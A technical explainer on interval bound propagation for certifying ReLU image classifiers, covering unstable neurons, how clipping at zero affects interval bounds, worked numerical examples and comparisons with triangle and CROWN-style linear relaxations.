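# ReLU clipping and unstable neurons in interval bound propagation

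## Interval bounds and the three states of a ReLU neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs when its input can lie anywhere in a given region. It works layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron that hold for all inputs in the region. Researchers use it to prove that image classifiers withstand small changes to a picture, but mainly to train classifiers for which such proofs succeed.

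Most of the networks in question are ReLU networks. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron's value is called the pre-activation before the ReLU and the post-activation after it.

Proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Attack algorithms can search for such changes, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, gives an example with an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, found no change that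 fooled the network, but an exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

### The property and the two rules

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. For an input x₀ with correct class t and a distance ε, the region to check contains every input that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, each pixel can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, independently of the others. The classifier is robust at x₀ if class t keeps the largest logit everywhere in that region. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so practical methods often compute bounds that are correct but loose.

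IBP makes about the simplest choice available. It encloses the possible values of each layer in a box, meaning one interval per neuron and no record of how the neurons relate to one another. The region around x₀ is already a box, with centre x₀ and radius ε in each coordinate. Two rules carry it through the network:

- An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, maps the centre c to Wc + b and the radius r to |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive.
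- A ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

The absolute values in the first rule cover the worst case, in which each input coordinate moves in whichever direction pushes the neuron furthest. One can also compute the same bounds without centres and radii. For the upper bound, one multiplies positive weights by the inputs' upper bounds and negative weights by their lower bounds. For the lower bound, one swaps the two. Gowal and colleagues prefer the centre form for affine layers because it takes two matrix multiplications instead of four. The ReLU rule works because the ReLU never decreases, so it maps the ends of the input interval to the ends of the output interval.

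The same group first presented training with these rules in a 2018 preprint, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Also in 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev published *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, which developed training with such bounds from abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values.

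A small network shows the arithmetic. Let the input be (1, 2) with ε = 0.5, so that x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [1.5, 2.5], and let there be three hidden neurons (own calculation):

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Centre | Radius | [l, u] | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 1 | [2, 4] | [2, 4] |
| h₂ | x₁ − 2x₂ | −3 | 1.5 | [−4.5, −1.5] | [0, 0] |
| h₃ | 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |

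Suppose the output is y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃. The intervals in the last column have centres 3, 0 and 1 and radii 1, 0 and 1. The affine rule gives y the centre 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 and the radius 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the IBP bounds on y are [0, 4].

### Active, inactive, unstable

The three hidden neurons also stand for the three things that can happen at a ReLU. A neuron is stably active if its lower bound is at least zero. Its pre-activation is never negative on the region, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, as with h₁. A neuron is stably inactive if its upper bound is at most zero, and then its output is zero for every input in the region, as with h₂. A neuron with a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, like h₃, is unstable: as far as the bounds tell, it may be on for some inputs and off for others. (Some authors put strict inequalities into the first two definitions, among them *An analysis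 of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025). The difference matters only when a bound is exactly zero.)

These labels come from exact verification, where they determine the running time. A verifier can replace a stably active ReLU with the identity and a stably inactive one with zero, both of which are linear. At an unstable ReLU it may have to branch and treat both cases, so with U unstable neurons the worst case grows like 2ᵁ, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it. IBP never branches. It applies the same rule to every neuron, which encloses an unstable ReLU's graph in a box that is considerably looser than the smallest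 convex set around the graph, a triangle.

Whether a neuron is stable or unstable depends on the input and ε as well as the network's weights. The radius of h₃ is 3ε, so at ε = 0.1 its interval shrinks to [0.2, 0.8] and the neuron is stably active. At ε = 0.5 with the input moved to (1, 5), the interval is [−4, −1] and the same neuron is stably inactive (own calculation). Papers also differ in the region they consider. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) uses the same three names for a neuron's behaviour over the entire input domain, and a neuron that switches somewhere in that domain may well be stable in a small box around one image.

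Whether a neuron is labeled stable or unstable also depends on the bounding method. Xiao and colleagues define a ReLU as stable if its pre-activation keeps the same sign over all allowed perturbations. The true range of the pre-activation is hard to compute, so they test the sign of computed bounds instead. IBP bounds are often too wide, so they can straddle zero when the true range does not.

### Lost correlation

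For any x in [0, 1], x − x is zero, but interval subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) turns this into a network in which one neuron computes −x and the next adds x back. In centre and radius form, x and −x both have radius 0.5. The affine rule uses the absolute values of the weights to compute the radius, so the two radii add up to 1 instead of cancelling.

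This is lost correlation, which much of the literature calls the dependency problem: the error of treating quantities that depend on the same inputs as if they varied independently. It gets worse over successive calculations, because each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) concludes that it particularly affects deep networks.

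IBP can lose the correlation between neurons even when all of them are stable. Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input z in [0, 1] and two hidden neurons, z + 2 and −z + 2, whose outputs the network adds. The hidden intervals are [2, 3] and [1, 2], so both neurons are stably active and the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. The sum is always 4, but IBP bounds it by [3, 5].

If that sum feeds another ReLU with a bias of −3.5, the pre-activation is always 0.5, but IBP gives [−0.5, 1.5], so the neuron counts as unstable (own calculation). Such a neuron is falsely unstable, meaning that its loose bounds cross zero but its true range does not. Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by up to 128.5 percent in the third layer of their networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An improved version, which cancels matching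 terms that pass through stably active neurons, kept the overestimate below 36.8 percent in that layer and below 0.4 percent in the first two.

How loose is an IBP bound, then? That needs something to compare it with. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, set two boxes side by side. The layer-by-layer box is what IBP computes, with a fresh enclosure after every layer. The smallest correct output box encloses the true outputs of the whole network as tightly as one interval per output allows. (The ratio of their widths is the propagation tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact.)

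In the example with three hidden neurons, the true range of y is [1, 3.5], while IBP gave [0, 4], which is 1.5 wider (own calculation). Every hidden interval in the table is exact, so the extra width arises when IBP combines them. For y to reach 0, h₁ would have to take its minimum of 2 while h₃ takes its maximum of 2. But h₁ equals 2 only at the corner (0.5, 1.5), where h₃ is 0.

Even the smallest box can contain combinations of outputs that never occur. If two ReLU neurons both return the same x in [0, 1], the reachable pairs form a diagonal line, and the smallest box around them is the unit square. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the wrapping effect and lists it separately from the dependency problem. The two are closely linked in IBP, which wraps the reachable set in a box after one layer and then treats the box's intervals as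 independent in the next. The smallest box gives the exact range of each output, but computing it is intractable for ReLU networks.

### From bounds to a proof, and to training

To prove robustness, we compute an upper bound on yᵢ − yₜ for each wrong class i, where yᵢ is the logit of that class and yₜ is the logit of the correct class t. If all these bounds are below zero, the network predicts class t for every input in the region. If any bound is above zero, the test is inconclusive, because the classifier may be fragile or the bound may just be loose. Mao and colleagues give an example of a small network where the true maximum of the difference is −0.3, so the network is robust, but the IBP bound is 0.6, so the proof fails.

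Subtracting the lower bound of yₜ from the upper bound of yᵢ can give a looser bound than bounding yᵢ − yₜ directly. Suppose yₜ = 3h and yᵢ = 2h for a hidden value h in [1, 2]. Subtracting the separate bounds gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the test fails. But yᵢ − yₜ = −h, which is at most −1, so the test passes if the difference is bounded directly (own calculation). Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last affine layer before they apply the bounds.

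Certified training builds this test into the learning process. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the wrong logits rise relative to the correct one. Robust training would lower the worst loss anywhere in the region, but finding that loss is generally intractable. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which is only a lower bound on the worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound, which it computes by feeding the bounds on the logit differences into the cross-entropy as if all the worst differences occurred together. Lowering this upper bound moves the weights towards values for which the proof succeeds. Surprisingly, networks trained with the loose IBP bounds have consistently outperformed those trained with tighter relaxations.

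Results are usually reported as verified error, the share of test inputs for which the verifier cannot prove that the prediction is correct over the whole region. Many papers report its complement, certified accuracy. Both depend on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, then tried a linear relaxation if it had not finished, and counted the image as an error if both failed. Their verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 8.05 percent, compared with 19.32 percent for the best earlier result.

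A network can resist attacks on far more images than a verifier can certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. A strong suite of attacks failed on 72.41 percent of the validation images, but the verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. A second network, trained with IBP bounds in its loss, resisted the attacks on slightly fewer images, 68.39 percent, but reached a certified accuracy of 65.08 percent.

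IBP is fast enough to run at every training step. An ordinary forward pass multiplies by each weight matrix once, while IBP does so twice, once for the centre and once for the radius, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Verifiers that run after training can use more computation, so *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes using IBP for the bounds during training and tighter methods for the final proof.

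In 2026, state-of-the-art certified training still relies on IBP, as Kaulen and colleagues write, and Melis and colleagues place it at the core of all recent leading methods, including their own. These methods mostly combine IBP with adversarial training, and the gain over IBP alone depends on ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Melis and colleagues report 65.08 percent certified accuracy for their method and 55.99 percent for IBP alone. At ε = 8/255 the figures are 35.84 and 35.28 percent, so carefully tuned plain IBP, a 2018 method, does nearly as well as any method built on it. SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, is the only method in their comparison that does clearly better at that radius, with 40.39 percent.

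## What clipping at zero does to an interval and to the layers after it

At every ReLU, IBP takes the pre-activation bounds [l, u] and replaces any negative bound with zero. This clipping either narrows the interval or leaves it unchanged, whereas affine layers usually widen intervals a great deal. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers in their experiments multiplied the radius by between 10 and 100. How much clipping offsets this widening depends on where the interval lies relative to zero and which of its bounds is loose.

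### How much width passes through

The width before the ReLU is u − l. The width after it depends on the neuron's state:

| State | Bounds after the ReLU | Width after | Width removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stably inactive (u ≤ 0) | [0, 0] | 0 | u − l |
| Unstable (l < 0 < u) | [0, u] | u | −l |
| Stably active (l ≥ 0) | [l, u] | u − l | 0 |

A ReLU reduces an interval's width by the length of the part below zero, so it never widens the interval. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, combines this with the affine rule, under which the widths entering a layer are |W| times the widths leaving the previous ReLU. Widths therefore compound with depth, and each ReLU contributes a factor of at most one.

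An unstable neuron may pass nearly all of its width or nearly none. In terms of centre and radius, it passes c + r out of 2r, which is a share of 1/2 + c/(2r). The interval [−1, 9] keeps nine tenths of its width and [−9, 1] keeps one tenth (own calculation). As the radius grows, the centre matters less and the share approaches one half. Müller and colleagues also consider the opposite limit. When the radius is close to zero, practically every neuron is stable and passes everything or nothing, so the layer as a whole keeps a share equal to its share of active neurons. (The average share is also one half in a network whose random weights are symmetric around zero, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derive.)

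The width of a neuron's bounds doesn't determine whether the neuron is stable. Tsay points out that a trained network could have narrow bounds that still straddle zero at many neurons, or wide bounds that lie on one side of it.

The ReLU rule is exact for a single interval. The exact output bounds of any activation function are its minimum and maximum over the interval, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that finding them can require solving a constrained optimization problem. The ReLU never decreases, so its minimum and maximum are its values at the two endpoints. It is also continuous, so each value in the output interval comes from some input in [l, u]. Melis and colleagues note that the same endpoint rule works for the sigmoid and tanh. Those functions have no flat stretch, so they can never shrink an interval to a single point as an inactive ReLU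 does.

IBP is exact for an affine layer in the same sense. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the centre and radius rule as the optimal box for one linear map. Each IBP step therefore produces the tightest possible box for the box it receives, and the looseness comes from the correlation IBP loses between steps.

Shi and colleagues write that inactive neurons have no relaxation error while active and unstable ones do. They consider pairs of inputs and outputs, so an active neuron can have relaxation error even when its output interval is exact. If an active neuron has the interval [1, 3], its output equals its input, and the possible pairs form a diagonal line. IBP's box includes the whole square around that line, so it doesn't record which inputs lead to which outputs, which is the limitation that *Introduction to Neural Network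 Verification* describes. An inactive neuron loses no such information because its output is zero for every input. The information lost at active and unstable neurons makes intervals too wide only when a later layer combines their outputs.

### What happens to errors from earlier layers

After the first layer, the interval that reaches a ReLU is usually too wide already. Let [l*, u*] be the true range of the pre-activation, which lies inside [l, u]. The lower error is l* − l, the upper error is u − u*, and together they make up the excess width. To see what survives the ReLU, we apply it to both intervals and compare the ends. In each example below, the lower and upper errors are both 1 before the ReLU (own calculation):

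| Neuron | Lower error after | Upper error after | True range and IBP bounds before, in the example | Excess width before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stably active | l* − l | u − u* | [2, 3] and [1, 4] | 2 and 2 |
| Truly unstable | 0 | u − u* | [−1, 2] and [−2, 3] | 2 and 1 |
| Stably inactive under the IBP bounds | 0 | 0 | [−3, −2] and [−4, −1] | 2 and 0 |
| Falsely unstable, truly inactive | 0 | u | [−2, −0.4] and [−3, 0.6] | 2 and 0.6 |
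| Falsely unstable, truly active | l* | u − u* | [0.3, 2] and [−0.7, 3] | 2 and 1.3 |

A stably active neuron passes on both errors in full, so stability alone does not keep the bounds tight. Mao and colleagues consider an input at which no pre-activation is exactly zero. On a small enough box around that input, every neuron is stable and the network is affine. IBP can still be loose there, and they measure the looseness by comparing the rates at which the IBP box and the smallest correct box grow.

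At a truly unstable neuron, clipping removes all the error in the lower bound, because the true minimum output and the computed lower bound are both zero, whether l was −2 or −200. The error in the upper bound is unchanged.

If a neuron is always inactive but IBP computes a positive upper bound u for its input, its true output is always zero, while its interval after clipping is [0, u]. The entire width u is excess. A neuron with u = 0.001 is falsely unstable but almost harmless, so how far the upper bounds overshoot zero matters more than how many neurons overshoot.

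Perhaps surprisingly, clipping reduces the error when a neuron is falsely unstable but truly active. The ReLU never clips this neuron's actual values, but IBP raises its lower bound from l to zero, so the lower error falls from l* − l to l*, however bad l was. The remaining error was already present in [l, u]. The false label itself adds none, because IBP applies the same rule to every neuron.

If the bounds are correct, a neuron whose true range crosses zero is never labelled stable, because the computed range contains the true one. *PREMAP* (2024) observes that, for the same reason, tightening the bounds can turn an unstable neuron into an active or inactive one, but never the reverse. The number of unstable neurons under IBP bounds is thus an upper limit on the true number. Xiao and colleagues rely on this when they train networks to have fewer unstable neurons. A penalty based on interval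 bounds may apply to some neurons that are already stable, but it also applies to every truly unstable one.

In all five cases, clipping removes the part of the error below zero and keeps the rest. In the next affine layer, the sign of each weight determines which bound the remaining error affects. An error in the upper bound raises the next neuron's upper bound if the weight is positive and lowers its lower bound if the weight is negative.

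Clipping an unstable neuron also tightens only one of the two bounds of any neuron it feeds (own calculation). Suppose the unstable neuron feeds the next layer through a weight w. If w is positive, the neuron would contribute the interval from wl to wu without clipping, and clipping raises the lower end from wl to 0. If w is negative, wl is the upper end, and clipping lowers it to 0.

One way to reduce the errors that get through is to compute tighter bounds by solving optimization problems for individual neurons, but this is slow. The method in *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (2021) therefore solves the slowest problems only for critical neurons, whose ReLU outputs the relaxation is likely to vastly overestimate.

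### Why the centre moves

Clipping also affects the centre of the interval. The IBP centre starts at the unperturbed input x₀, and affine layers keep it equal to the network's activations on x₀. Stable ReLUs do too, because they map a centre c to c if the neuron is active and to 0 if it is inactive, which is ReLU(c) in both cases.

At an unstable neuron the output interval is [0, u], with centre u/2 = (c + r)/2. If c is positive or zero, then ReLU(c) = c, and the new centre exceeds it by (r − c)/2. If c is negative, then ReLU(c) = 0, and the new centre exceeds it by (r + c)/2. Both results equal

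(r − |c|)/2.

This shift is always positive, since an unstable neuron has |c| < r. It is largest, at r/2, when the interval is centred on zero, and it shrinks to zero as the neuron approaches stability. Tsay penalizes min(−l, u) during training and calls it the distance to stability, because it is how far the nearer bound would have to move for the neuron to become stable. For an unstable neuron, min(−l, u) equals r − |c|, so the centre shifts by half the distance to stability (own calculation).

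The shift carries over to later layers, and negative weights reverse its direction. In the earlier example with three hidden neurons, clipping moved the centre of h₃ from 0.5 to 1. Because h₃ has weight −1 in the output, the IBP centre of y is 2, while the network's output at the centre of the input region is 2.5 (own calculation).

Clipping at zero raises the centre of an unstable neuron's interval by −l/2, where l is the lower bound before clipping, and reduces the radius by the same amount. The bounds get no looser, since the upper bound is unchanged and the lower bound rises to zero, but the shift in the centre complicates the interpretation of the training loss. Müller and colleagues split the upper bound on a logit difference into its centre and its radius. They treat the centre as an accuracy term, meaning the margin by which the network gets the central input right or wrong, and the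 radius as a robustness term. This works only if the centre is the network's output at the central input. They acknowledge that unstable ReLUs introduce a slight shift and argue that such neurons are rare in networks with certified training. In the adversarially trained network they use for comparison, IBP bounds leave most neurons unstable, so the split would separate accuracy from robustness much less cleanly.

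### A network worked in full

The following network has one input and two ReLU layers, and it is small enough to follow every error from start to finish (own calculation throughout). Let x lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). Write s for their sum, p for s − 1.2 and q for 1.5 − s. The second ReLU layer takes p and q as its pre-activations, and the output is

z = ReLU(q) − 2·ReLU(p).

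| Quantity | True range | IBP bounds |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ and y₂, each | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| s = y₁ + y₂ | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| p = s − 1.2 | [−1.2, −0.2] | [−1.2, 0.8] |
| q = 1.5 − s | [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| ReLU(p) | [0, 0] | [0, 0.8] |
| ReLU(q) | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] |
| z | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1.6, 1.5] |

Both first-layer neurons are truly unstable, and their bounds are exact before and after the ReLU, but the bound on their sum s is loose. At most one of y₁ and y₂ can be positive, so s equals the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. IBP adds the two upper bounds and gets 2, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The correlation between y₁ and y₂ is lost, as in the earlier case, and such losses typically make interval bounds grow exponentially with depth, as *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* notes.

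The upper error of 1 in s makes both second-layer neurons, p and q, falsely unstable. The weight from s to p is positive, so the error remains an upper error and raises p's upper bound from −0.2 to 0.8. Since p is truly inactive, its true output is 0, and the upper error after ReLU is 0.8. The weight from s to q is negative, so the error becomes a lower error and reduces q's lower bound from 0.5 to −0.5. The neuron q is truly active, and clipping its lower bound to 0 reduces the lower error from 1 to 0.5. In the output layer, ReLU(p) has weight −2, which turns its upper error of 0.8 into a lower error of 1.6. Adding the 0.5 from q gives 2.1, the difference between the true minimum of 0.5 and the IBP bound of −1.6.

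If we skip the second clipping and pass the bounds on p and q straight to the output, the output interval is [−2.1, 3.9], with a width of 6. These bounds on z are still correct, because both neurons are unstable and [l, u] therefore contains [0, u]. Clipping reduces the width by nearly half, to 3.1. Most of the reduction is at the upper end, which falls from 3.9 to the exact maximum of 1.5, while the lower end rises only from −2.1 to −1.6.

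If z is the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit, then proving robustness requires a positive lower bound on z. The true minimum of z is 0.5, so the network is robust, but the proof fails with or without the second clipping.

Leaving out the first clipping as well gives [−2.1, 9.9], with a width of 12. So the first clipping also halves the width of the output interval, but it doesn't change the lower bound, which is the one that matters for the proof. The lower bound depends on how large s can get, which depends on the upper bounds of y₁ and y₂, and clipping an unstable neuron never lowers its upper bound.

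The two falsely unstable neurons do not introduce any new error. If s really could take every value from 0 to 2, z would range over exactly [−1.6, 1.5], because both terms of z fall or stay level as s grows. The bounds after s are therefore as tight as the interval [0, 2] allows. The second layer only amplifies the error that IBP made when it added y₁ and y₂.

In the same example, the looser bound halves the input radius that IBP can certify. For x in [−ε, ε], IBP bounds s by 2ε instead of ε. The network's output stays positive for ε below 1.3, but IBP can prove this only for ε below 0.65.

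Splitting the input region into [−1, 0] and [0, 1] repairs the proof. On [0, 1], the second neuron is stably inactive, s has the exact bounds [0, 1], and IBP returns the exact output range of [0.5, 1.5]. The same happens on [−1, 0]. Splitting never loosens the output bounds, because *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that a box inside the original input box always gives an output interval inside the original one. Linear relaxations can also repair the proof because they keep track of the input x that y₁ and y₂ share, which a box cannot do.

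Larger networks behave the same way. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares interval arithmetic with symbolic propagation on six networks of three to six layers. Symbolic propagation describes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs and of one new variable for each unstable ReLU. With input intervals 0.02 wide, the output widths averaged 210 under interval arithmetic and 0.41 under symbolic propagation.

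In the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the width was 1,088.51 with interval arithmetic and 1.20 with symbolic bounds. The symbolic bounds are also correct, so the true width is at most 1.20, and over 99.8 percent of the interval arithmetic width was excess (own calculation). In the smallest network, with three layers of 50 neurons, the widths were 4.70 and 0.62. Interval arithmetic clips at every ReLU layer in all of these networks, but clipping falls far short of cancelling the growth in width.

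### Using a ReLU to remove upper errors

An ordinary ReLU leaves upper errors unchanged, but a network can turn them into lower errors before applying the ReLU. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − v) returns v if v is at most 1 and returns 1 otherwise. Because v has a negative weight in 1 − v, an upper error in v becomes a lower error in 1 − v, which the ReLU can remove.

Suppose we insert this function into the worked network, applied to s. The true range of 1 − s is [0, 1], but its IBP bounds are [−1, 1]. Clipping gives [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1] again, which is the exact range of s. IBP then correctly classifies p as stably inactive and q as stably active, and it returns the exact output range of [0.5, 1.5] (own calculation). The added neuron is falsely unstable, but it makes the output bounds exact without changing the function the network computes for inputs in [−1,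 1].

Baader and colleagues use the same trick to prove a general theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region lie within δ of the function's exact range on that box. They cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build each slice as a sum of bumps with values between 0 and 1. When a box lies where the slice should be at its full height, one bump must equal 1. The other bumps can add an uncertain, non-negative amount, so the sum might have the interval [1 + p₁, 1 + p₂]. The clip reduces this to [1, 1]. Each slice can therefore loosen the bounds by at most its own height, and at most four slices loosen them at all.

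Interval bounds can be loose for one network and exact for another that computes the same function. Baader and colleagues give an example with two networks whose output is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 for larger x. For x in [0, 1], interval analysis gives [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

Their theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists. It provides no training method, and they leave open how large the network must be and how hard it is to find. According to *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), there are one-dimensional datasets of just three points that no ReLU network can classify with complete interval proofs. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that the bounds are within δ of the exact range. The same paper proves that networks with a single hidden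 layer fail on some simple datasets even when the proofs need not be complete, although one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function if no proof is required.

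## Why a box cannot use the triangle relaxation

IBP's ReLU rule is exact for a single interval, so no other way of bounding one ReLU gives a narrower output interval. State-of-the-art verifiers bound unstable neurons with sloping lines instead of boxes, which usually gives much tighter output bounds on ordinarily trained networks. The bounds are tighter because the lines capture the relation between a neuron's input and its output, which a box doesn't.

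### The triangle around one neuron

Let x be the pre-activation of an unstable neuron, with bounds [l, u], and let y be its output. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the possible pairs of x and y with three linear constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The graph of the ReLU over [l, u] is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The third constraint is the chord between the two ends of the graph. Together the constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) describes this triangle as the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. No linear constraints on x and y alone can be tighter.

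The triangle has area −lu/2. IBP allows every input-output pair in a box of width u − l and height u, which has area u(u − l). The triangle therefore fills −l/(2(u − l)) of the box, which is always less than half. For the interval [−9, 1] the two areas are 4.5 and 10, and for [−1, 9] they are 4.5 and 90 (own calculation). The box is therefore a much looser fit for a neuron that is on for most of its interval than for one that is off for most of it.

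If the neuron is stable, the triangle shrinks to a line segment with no area. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) uses this in training. It adds the triangle's area, computed from IBP bounds, to the loss so that linear methods can verify the finished network more easily.

The triangle relaxation doesn't change the interval for y. The lowest points of the triangle have y = 0 and the highest has y = u, so its projection onto y is [0, u], which is what clipping gives. The triangle does rule out some pairs of x and y, such as a very negative x with a large y. This can only help if a later layer combines y with something else that depends on x, and if the constraints on y still refer to x at that point. IBP passes only the bounds 0 and u to the next layer, so the relation between x and y is lost.

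The triangle also depends on l, whereas clipping a box replaces any negative lower bound with 0 and so removes any error in it. At x = 0 the chord has height −lu/(u − l). With u = 2, this is 1 if l = −2 and 1.98 if l = −200 (own calculation). An l that is too low lifts the chord towards the flat line y = u, so tightening l can help a verifier that uses triangles.

### Two neurons that share an input

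A small network shows how much the relation to the input matters (own calculation throughout). Its input x lies in [−1, 1], its two neurons compute y₁ = ReLU(x + b) and y₂ = ReLU(−x + b), and its output is y₁ + y₂. Both pre-activations range over [b − 1, b + 1], so as the bias b increases, both neurons go from stably inactive to unstable to stably active.

| Bias | State of both neurons | True range of y₁ + y₂ | IBP bounds | Excess width |
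|---|---|---|---|---|
| b ≤ −1 | Stably inactive | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | 0 |
| b from −1 to 0 | Unstable | [0, 1 + b] | [0, 2 + 2b] | 1 + b |
| b from 0 to 1 | Unstable | [2b, 1 + b] | [0, 2 + 2b] | 1 + 3b |
| b ≥ 1 | Stably active | [2b, 2b] | [2b − 2, 2b + 2] | 4 |

At b = 0, the output is the sum s from the earlier network with two ReLU layers. For b between −1 and 0, the excess width has the same cause as in that network. IBP adds the two neurons' maxima, even though the neurons reach them at opposite ends of the input interval.

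For b between 0 and 1, both neurons are on when x lies between −b and b. Their sum there is (x + b) + (−x + b) = 2b and is larger everywhere else, so the true minimum is 2b. IBP still gives a minimum of 0, because each neuron can be off for some input and IBP allows both to be off at once. The excess width now grows three times as fast with b as before.

Once b reaches 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The network's input then cancels, so the output is always 2b, but IBP gives an interval of width 4. As b rises from 0 to 1, the excess width grows from 1 to 4 while the number of unstable neurons stays at two. When both neurons become stable, the excess width remains 4.

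The triangle relaxation gives the exact range of y₁ + y₂ for every b. For unstable neurons, l = b − 1 and u = b + 1, so the chords are y₁ ≤ (1 + b)(x + 1)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 + b)(1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 + b. For the lower bound, y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 give 0, while y₁ ≥ x + b and y₂ ≥ −x + b give 2b. The larger of the two is the true minimum. For stable neurons, the constraints reduce to the ReLU's own straight line, so x again cancels exactly.

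A linear relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons, because the ReLU is already linear over a stable neuron's input range. In this network, IBP loses the most precision at active neurons, where the linear relaxation loses none.

The triangle relaxation is not always exact at unstable neurons. For x in [−1, 1], the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) ranges from 0 to 0.5. The triangle relaxation bounds it by [−0.5, 0.75] and IBP by [−1, 1] (own calculation). The triangle's interval is 0.75 wider than the true range, which is half the excess width of IBP's.

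The triangle relaxation also loses information about the layer before the ReLU, because it treats the pre-activation as a single number. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs in [0, 1]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the output is 0, but the chord allows 0.5. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the tightest convex relaxation in terms of the separate inputs. For this neuron, it adds the constraints y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂, which force the output to 0 at that point (own calculation from their formula). This relaxation may need exponentially many constraints, but they show that an algorithm can find the most violated one in linear time, so a verifier can add constraints as needed.

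### One line above and one line below

With a triangle at every neuron, bounding the output is a linear program. Faster methods keep only one line above and one line below each ReLU and work backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, they replace each neuron's output with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative. They repeat this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. They insert the interval for each input only at the end, so terms in the same input can cancel first.

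For an unstable neuron, the upper line is normally the chord. Methods differ in the lower line:

- DeepZ uses y ≥ ux/(u − l), which runs through the origin parallel to the chord. DeepZ describes sets as zonotopes, which *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* notes are restricted to parallel lines.
- CROWN and DeepPoly use y ≥ 0 if |l| is larger than u, and y ≥ x if u is larger. This leaves the smaller area between the two lines. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the two analyses as equivalent.
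- α-CROWN uses y ≥ αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1, and searches for good values by gradient descent.

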